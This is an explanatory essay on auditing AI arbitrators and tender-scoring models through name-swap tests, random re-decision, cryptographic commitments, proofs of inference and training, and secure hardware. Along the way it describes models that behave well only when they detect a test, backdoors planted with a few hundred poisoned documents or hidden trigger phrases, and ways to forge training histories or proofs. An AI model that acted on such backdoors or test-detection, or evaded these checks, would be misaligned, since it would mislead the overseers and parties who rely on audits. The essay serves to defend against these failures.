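The strongest argument for an AI arbitrator is that an investigator can change the details of a case, run it again and see whether the decision changes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) made this argument about discrimination in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. If you ask a human arbitrator whether she would have ruled the same way if the large contractor had been the small one, she may lie or not know. Kleinberg and colleagues add that testing an algorithm this way works only if the law requires builders to keep their data and algorithms and open them to examination.

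An auditor could test the AI Arbitrator this way by taking 400 closed disputes between a large contractor and a small one and having the system draft each award twice, the second time with the names exchanged. The auditor would also have to exchange the names in every invoice and letter. Developers use similar paired prompts to test for political slant, but here the auditor would look at who wins.

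If the names don't matter, the same arguments should win both times, though the winning argument will sometimes change by chance. When it does, the same name has won twice with opposite arguments. If there are 30 such cases, the large contractor should be the one that won twice in about 15. A split of 24 to 6, or a more uneven one, would happen by chance only about once in 700 tests.

Swapping the parties' roles is harder. The auditor could rewrite a contractor's claim for an unpaid $20,000 as an owner's claim for the return of $20,000 already paid. If the evidence clearly shows that the work was worthless, the owner should end up with the money in both versions. But claimants normally have to prove their case, so when the evidence is poor, whoever is claiming may rightly lose. A changed result would then not prove bias, but it would be a reason for a lawyer to read the file.

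Exchanging the parties' names can't reveal a rule that favours one kind of party. Claude Opus 4.8 read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour, and would presumably have done the same for any other company in Lemon's position. Many courts do the opposite and read an ambiguous term against whoever wrote it.

Outsiders may already be able to try a version of this test. In March the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a simulated decision using the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. A trade association could enter old disputes with the names exchanged, though it would have to trust the AAA to run both systems on the same model and instructions. The simulator may also help repeat customers, because a contractor with 50 disputes a year can learn which arguments work, while a small firm with one dispute has little chance to.

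### Deciding a random sample again

A model might behave well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. An independent panel can avoid this problem by checking real awards. Someone outside the AAA would draw awards at random after the arbitrators had signed them, when it would be too late for the software to behave better. Three other arbitrators would then decide each dispute again from the parties' original documents, without seeing the AI's summaries or the first award.

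The sample size depends on how often favouritism changes an award. If it has changed a share p of all awards, the chance that a random sample of n awards includes none of the changed ones is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one, (1 − p)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p.

| Share of awards that are tilted | Cases needed if the panel recognises every tilted award | Cases needed if it recognises half |
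|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The panel may not recognise even half of the tilted awards, because honest arbitrators also disagree. Suppose it would have decided 15% of untilted cases differently. In a sample of 149 with 2% tilted, it would disagree with about 22 untilted awards and up to three tilted ones, and could not tell which were which. The panel should therefore record who gained in each disagreement. If the same company or the same kind of party gained in most of them, the AAA would have reason to investigate.

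The formula also assumes a large number of awards. If a system produces 1,000 awards a year and one of them is tilted, the panel has to redo 950 for a 95% chance of including it. While the AI Arbitrator has only a few cases, a panel could redo them all. With a larger caseload, redoing 149 cases at $6,000 each would cost about $900,000, and redoing 2,995 would cost about $18 million, which makes no sense for disputes of $25,000 or less.

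Random samples are therefore likely to catch widespread bias but can easily miss rare, targeted favours. If a new model version wrongly tilted 10% of awards, the same share that changed in Lemon's favour in the Kleros test, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A bribed builder would choose a valuable award to tilt, and the sample would probably miss it if it were the only one tilted that year.

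For this reason, a panel should review all high-value cases separately. If 990 of the 1,000 awards concern $20,000 each and the other ten concern $2 million each, redoing those ten would cover about half the money in dispute. The builder could tilt small cases instead, but would need 100 of them to move as much money as one large case. That is 10% of all awards, so the sample of 29 would probably include at least one of them.

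### Software independence

Such checks are meant to make a system "software-independent", a standard that Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US standards agency NIST proposed for voting systems in 2006. Under this standard, an undetected fault in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots that voters mark and machines scan can meet it. If the software miscounts, officials can discover the error by counting enough of the paper by hand, even if nobody finds the fault in the code. Eddie Tipton's lottery computers did not meet the standard, because a rigged draw left no record outside the software to compare with the winning numbers.

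In arbitration, the parties' original documents can serve as a check on the AI, as paper ballots do on a voting machine. This requires somebody to keep the documents exactly as the parties filed them, and reviewers to read them. Reviewers who read only the AI's summary are like election officials who check a voting machine by reading its printout. But unlike a clearly marked ballot, which has one correct reading, an invoice can lead two honest arbitrators to different conclusions, so favouritism in a close case may be undetectable however carefully the documents are kept.

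Rivest and Wack also define a stronger standard, under which officials can correct a wrong result without holding the election again. The AI Arbitrator does not meet it. After an award, the parties have ten business days to ask for corrections, and the arbitrator can fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. If a panel found a tilted award a year later, the AAA could repair the system for future customers, but the losing party would still have to persuade a court to set the award aside. The AAA could avoid this by having the panel decide its sampled cases before the awards become final, or by promising a new hearing to anyone whose award turns out to be tilted.

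## Cryptographic proof of how a decision was made

A panel that re-decides a sample of cases needs the parties' documents and several hours of expert time per case. Cryptographic proof takes less work, but it checks only whether an authority followed its own rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains that an authority can prove it fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everyone, without publishing the rule.

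Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" for a process in which the authority applies the same rule to every decision and records that rule before it knows whom the rule will affect. In such a process, anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision, and no interested party controls any random numbers the process needs. They add that a regular procedure can still apply a bad policy.

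Publishing the rule would be simpler, but a tax office that listed its signs of fraud would help cheats avoid them, and a lender's formula may be a trade secret. Even when the rule is public, a rejected applicant can't tell whether the decision maker used it in her case.

A commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, deals with part of this problem. The authority computes a short code from a file and a long random number, called the opening key, and publishes the code. Later it reveals the file and the key, and anyone can check that they match the code. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that matches. The key prevents a bidder from guessing likely wordings of a one-page prompt, computing the code for each and looking for a match.

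A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. In Kroll and colleagues' design, the authority commits separately to the rule, the inputs and the outcome, then proves that applying the rule to those inputs gives that outcome. The public can check the proof without seeing any of the three.

Suppose a ministry uses a language model to score ten bids for a road contract. It keeps the model and its instructions secret, because a bidder who had them could try thousands of wordings to find one that scored higher. Albania has promised that Diella, its AI minister for public tenders, will be auditable at every stage. Providing that auditability with cryptography would take roughly the following five steps.

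### Step 1: the ministry seals the model and the criteria

Before any bid arrives, the ministry puts the model's weights, the system prompt, the scoring criteria and the software into one package. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to the package in the official gazette, where the date is hard to fake.

The ministry can no longer rewrite the criteria after reading the bids and present the new text as the original. It could still seal five packages and later open the one that favors a friend, so the law has to allow only one per tender. It could also claim to have lost the opening key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the contents would count against the ministry.

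The package must also specify where random numbers come from, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a bid's score has a standard deviation of four points between runs, an official can raise it by about 7.5 points on average by running the model 20 times and keeping the highest score. The ministry can prevent this by making the model always choose the most probable word, or by combining random numbers that all the bidders committed to in advance. The second method works if at least one bidder is honest and every bidder reveals their number.

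Sealing the package does not prove that the ministry scores bids with it, or prevent someone from writing the criteria to favor a particular firm. Kroll and colleagues want the rule fixed before anyone knows whom it will affect, but in a small country the ministry can probably name most of the firms that will bid for a road.

### Step 2: the bidders seal their bids

Each bidder publishes a commitment to its bid before the deadline and opens it afterwards. Kroll and colleagues compare commitments to the board game Diplomacy, in which players write their moves in secret and a game master reveals them all at once.

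Until the deadline, officials have only a meaningless code for each bid, so they can no longer read a rival's price and pass it to a favored bidder. The favored bidder also can't lower its price after seeing the other bids. If a page goes missing from a bid, the bidder can show that the ministry's copy does not match the commitment.

Bidders can still abuse their right not to open a sealed bid. Suppose a contractor controls three companies that seal bids of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 million euros. After learning that the lowest rival bid is 1.5 million, the contractor opens the 1.4 million bid and claims to have lost the key to the 1.2 million one, which earns it an extra 200,000 euros. A deposit larger than the likely gain would discourage this.

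Sealed bids also can't stop companies from agreeing on prices beforehand or inflating the estimates that set the price ceiling, as prosecutors allege in the Albanian tenders. If a bid contains a hidden phrase that triggers a backdoor, the commitment preserves the phrase along with the rest of the bid.

### Step 3: the ministry proves each score

Someone who sends text to a model on another party's computer sees only the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions that the sender could miss, including a smaller model, a shortened input and a different system prompt. A proof of inference rules these out by showing that the sealed model produced a particular output from a particular input.

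Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the ministry claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, r, and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes 75 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

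Proof systems extend this idea so that the checker needs only commitments to the matrices. The random challenges come from hashing what the prover has already committed to, so the prover cannot choose convenient ones. For steps other than multiplication, such as rounding, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

These methods need whole numbers, whereas models normally run on rounded decimals whose last digits depend on the chip and the order of the additions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with an integer version that gives the same result every time. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, the integer version's most probable next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. A ministry would have to run the integer version in practice and test that version for quality and bias.

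These proofs have quickly become more efficient. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an overhead of 249 to 341 times for an older system, zkLLM, compared with running a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. It handles 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds.

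The largest model with proofs of this kind is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the system that proves its answers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 chip proves about 110 tokens a second, which takes 72 to 94 times the usual chip time. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, once per model, and anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds without a graphics chip. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

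An overhead of 50 times hardly matters for a tender, though it would ruin a company that serves a popular chatbot. At Solberg's prices, proving the score of a 25-page bid of about 16,000 tokens would cost roughly 28 cents, and proving all ten bids would take just over an hour on one chip. Length is a bigger obstacle. A 200-page bid has perhaps 130,000 tokens, eight times the longest text Solberg proved, and the FlashProve tests used only 1,024 tokens, or less than two pages. The ministry would have to score long bids in parts.

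FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg notes that it does not check random sampling and by default checks only the next token. One token could be enough if the model's whole answer is a score such as "81". Solberg's system checks every token of an answer and how the model sampled it, but its proofs leak a little information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. A ministry with a secret model should therefore show these proofs only to an auditor.

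Methods that need less computation check only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to everything a 7-billion-parameter model computed, then opens a few randomly chosen paths through it. A full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. Song's design samples blocks of the ordinary calculation, so a provider would not have to switch to an integer version. However, its default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the calculation or of the generated tokens, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from what the design covers. That may be acceptable to a customer who worries about getting a cheaper model, but it would be useless for a tender in which changing one token turns 80 points into 90.

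With a full proof for every bid, an employee can no longer add a sentence to the prompt at 1:55 and delete it at 3:05, because the altered prompt would not match the sealed one. Officials also can't overwrite a score or give the model a summary instead of the bid. But if the builder trained the sealed model to favour one firm, the ministry will produce a valid proof of a biased score. The proof will also be valid if a bid triggers a backdoor, including the kind that no efficient test can find, according to the theorem about lending models.

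### Step 4: the builder proves where the model came from

To address bias that was already in the model, the builder would have to prove which data and training code produced the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes this as much harder than proving an answer, because training takes a long time, involves chance, and requires far more computation. Researchers have tried rerunning some or all of the training, zero-knowledge proofs, and secure hardware.

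*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed the original scheme for partial reruns, mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals, and a verifier repeats the training between a few of them. The scheme assumed that faking a convincing series of checkpoints would take as much computation as real training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) disproved this within months by producing fakes with much less computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found attacks that needed even less and worked across different settings of the check. It concluded that nobody can design a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works.

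The attacks exploit the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the data. A dishonest builder could train a model to favour a firm, then invent a training history that ends at the same weights. It could pass off weights close to the final ones as a random starting point, or make up training examples that push the weights in the direction it wants.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to close these gaps in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). In their method, the builder gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The builder must also fix the random seed in advance, in a way the verifier can check, so that the builder can't choose convenient starting weights or a convenient data order.

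The verifier reruns a few segments of the training. Call the checkpoint at the start of a segment W₀, the declared checkpoint at the end W, and the result of the rerun Ŵ. The verifier calculates

error = distance(Ŵ, W) ÷ average of distance(Ŵ, W₀) and distance(W, W₀)

and accepts the segment if the error is small. It can't demand an exact match, because chips round slightly differently from run to run. If training moved the weights by 10 units and the rerun ended 0.5 units from the declared checkpoint, the error is about 5%.

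Reruns take a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues added a test that takes little enough to use on every segment. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this effect gradually fades. The verifier samples the documents that the builder says it used in a segment and checks whether the model's predictions of them suddenly improved at the next checkpoint, compared with its predictions of texts it never saw. The verifier sets a cutoff that separates the 10% of unseen texts with the least improvement. Skipped documents would behave like unseen texts, so if only 2% of the declared documents fall below the cutoff, the builder skipped at most about 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, of the segment.

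The tests worked on GPT-2 and on models with up to 1 billion parameters, and caught all the attacks published against the earlier scheme. They can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used for the original training. Choi and colleagues describe them as an opening proposal and don't prove that they resist new attacks.

They also concede that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. This is a serious weakness because 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. Suppose the builder saves 10,000 checkpoints and the verifier reruns 1% of the segments between them. If all 250 documents are in one segment, the verifier has a 99% chance of missing it. If the builder spreads them over 250 segments, the verifier has about a 92% chance of rerunning at least one. But that segment contains 26 million tokens, so one extra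 document would probably change the weights by less than rounding noise normally does.

The verifier must also see the data and weights, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) predicts that developers will refuse to share them. A ministry can insist on access to its own contractor's fine-tuning data, but it has little leverage over the company that built the underlying model.

A full rerun could catch a single changed document. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, an auditor who doubts a result repeats the whole training, with rounding controlled so that different chips produce the same results. If the final weights differ, a binary search finds the step where the two runs diverged, in about 17 comparisons for a run of 100,000 steps. The auditor has to pay for a second training run, which rules out the largest models. But a ministry's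 fine-tuning on a few thousand old bids might take only hours, and repeating all of it is probably the most practical form of step 4.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a builder keep its data secret, but they can't yet cover training a large model from scratch. Researchers have had more success with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of additional numbers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per training step, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. A laptop can check the final proof in a fifth of a second. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured another such system, VeriLoRA, at 44.7 seconds for 64 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model.

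Full training adjusts every weight over trillions of tokens. Even if proving it cost only 50 times as much as doing it, as with Solberg's proofs of answers, the proof for a $20 million training run would cost $1 billion. Buyers also have reason to check what a "proof of training" covers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses that name for a proof that sealed weights reach a stated score on public text, which a model could do whatever other data its builder had used.

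Secure hardware avoids most of this extra computation because the chip does the ordinary calculation and then signs a statement about it. The manufacturer places a secret signing key in each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a code for each program before running it and signs the list. A verifier uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature, then compares the codes with those of the approved programs. An approved training program could record which data went in and which weights came out. This process, called attestation, can also cover an answer in step 3.

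According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design in June 2025 in which a server releases decryption keys only to a machine that has started with the expected software. They described it as an early sketch.

Attestation offers weak protection against people with physical access to the machine. noze reports that NVIDIA treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope for the protected mode on its H100 chips. An agency that scores bids on its own servers has physical access to them for years, and its staff are among the people bidders have most reason to distrust.

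If one of these methods worked perfectly, a builder could no longer train on secret examples while declaring a clean dataset. The builder could still declare a biased dataset, such as past awards that went to a ruling party's friends, or innocent-looking number sequences that carry a hidden preference. Either would pass every check, because the builder did train on the data it declared.

### Step 5: the ministry proves a fairness property

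The ministry could also prove whether changing a bidder's name changes the model's score. Kroll and colleagues give a similar example, proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The ministry could score 200 old bids under two company names each and publish a step 3 proof for every score. At 28 cents a proof, 400 scores would cost about $110 and take 44 hours on one chip. Outsiders would no longer have to trust the ministry to run the name test honestly, as long as someone independent picked the bids and names after the ministry had sealed the model.

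This proves only how the model behaved on those 200 bids. Proving something about every possible bid is far harder. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a measure of fairness from a model's weights and summary figures about its inputs, without using a particular dataset. It took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, which is about 0.012% of the size of Llama 4 Maverick. *Certified but Private* (2026) proves guarantees about networks that recognise handwritten digits, and took 45 to 116 seconds for networks with three layers of only 20 units.

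A proof stops the ministry from claiming a property that its model lacks, but the ministry can still choose which property to prove. For example, the earlier criterion gives twenty extra points for a recent bridge longer than 400 metres, which only one firm has built. If the ministry swaps the names on two bids and changes nothing else, the bid with the bridge wins both times. The model therefore passes the name test, even though the same firm gets every contract.

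The table compares the main systems. The costs are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different chips and proved different things.

| System | What it checks | Largest model | Time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, FlashProve | An answer | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens, in bulk | 72–94 times running the model |
| Solberg, Sable | An answer | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41–50 times running the model |
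| VeriLoRA, in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* | LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | 44.7 seconds for 64 tokens | Not reported |
| Choi and colleagues | A training transcript | 1 billion in the main experiments | Not reported | From 1.3% of the training |
| *FairZK* | A fairness measure | 47 million | 343 seconds | One proof per model |

### Whom bidders still have to trust

Attestation requires trust in the chip maker. Song points out that it depends on the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware and its ability to stop secrets from leaking through side effects such as power use. Anyone who stole a signing key could sign statements about programs that never ran. Mathematical proofs do not have this weakness, which is the main reason to accept the extra computation they require.

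Somebody also has to keep the opening keys. If one official at the ministry has the only copy, that official can prevent anyone from examining the sealed model. The ministry could deposit copies with a court and the national audit office on the day it seals the package.

Bidders then need a program to check the proofs, and few could write one. If they download it from the ministry's website, a dishonest ministry could supply a program that always prints "valid". Eddie Tipton's lottery fraud worked similarly, since the auditors approved one file and the machines ran another. Bidders are safer with a program from an independent source, or with two from different sources.

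Programs written in good faith can have faults too. Solberg's system does arithmetic that wraps around at about 2 billion, as a clock does at 12, so it must check that no number has grown large enough to wrap. In one test, Solberg forged a step of the calculation by making a number wrap. The verifier rejected the forgery, but accepted it after he removed a single limit from the software. A programmer who left out that limit by mistake would have built a system that accepts false proofs.

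Anthropic's researchers reduced this risk by writing a second verifier, slower than the fast one, in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proving that it accepts only what their security theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, the researchers still don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, and someone has to compare them by hand.

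A failed check also needs an agreed consequence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that a mismatch does not show whether somebody cheated or a machine malfunctioned. A ministry could therefore blame every failure on a bug. The tender rules should exclude any score without a valid proof, whatever the reason.

No proof can show that the training data or the criteria are fair, because that is a judgement about what the public wants from its roads and contractors. But cryptography can make it harder to hide who made that judgement and when. If the ministry has to open the sealed criteria after the award, a losing bidder can read the rule about 400-metre bridges and challenge it in court.

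### Whether open weights would be simpler

The ministry could avoid most of this by using a model with published weights and also publishing its prompt and training data. A losing bidder could then run its own bid through the model and compare the scores, and outside researchers could look for bias in ways the ministry never thought of. This needs no new cryptography, and for many public decisions it would be a large improvement on what citizens get now.

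However, publishing a model does not show that the ministry uses it. xAI published Grok's prompts, but a line the company blamed for antisemitic posts never appeared in the published history. Rerunning a bid helps, but ordinary rounding differences can change a close result, so the ministry could dismiss a one-point mismatch as noise. *TOPLOC* addresses this problem when the checker has the weights. The operator stores a small fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm.

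Open weights also make full proofs easier to use. If the weights are already public, the leak in Solberg's proofs does not matter, and anyone can recompute the commitment from the published file.

If the ministry published its model before a tender, bidders could use it to polish their wording until their score rises. The ministry can largely avoid this by sealing the model before the tender and publishing it after the award. Bidders in the next tender would know the old model, so the ministry would need to change its prompt or model each time.

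Training data is the harder part because few developers of leading models release theirs. Without it, nobody can repeat the training or search for planted documents. A ministry that builds on such a model can publish its own prompt, criteria and fine-tuning examples, but it has to trust the developer about the rest.
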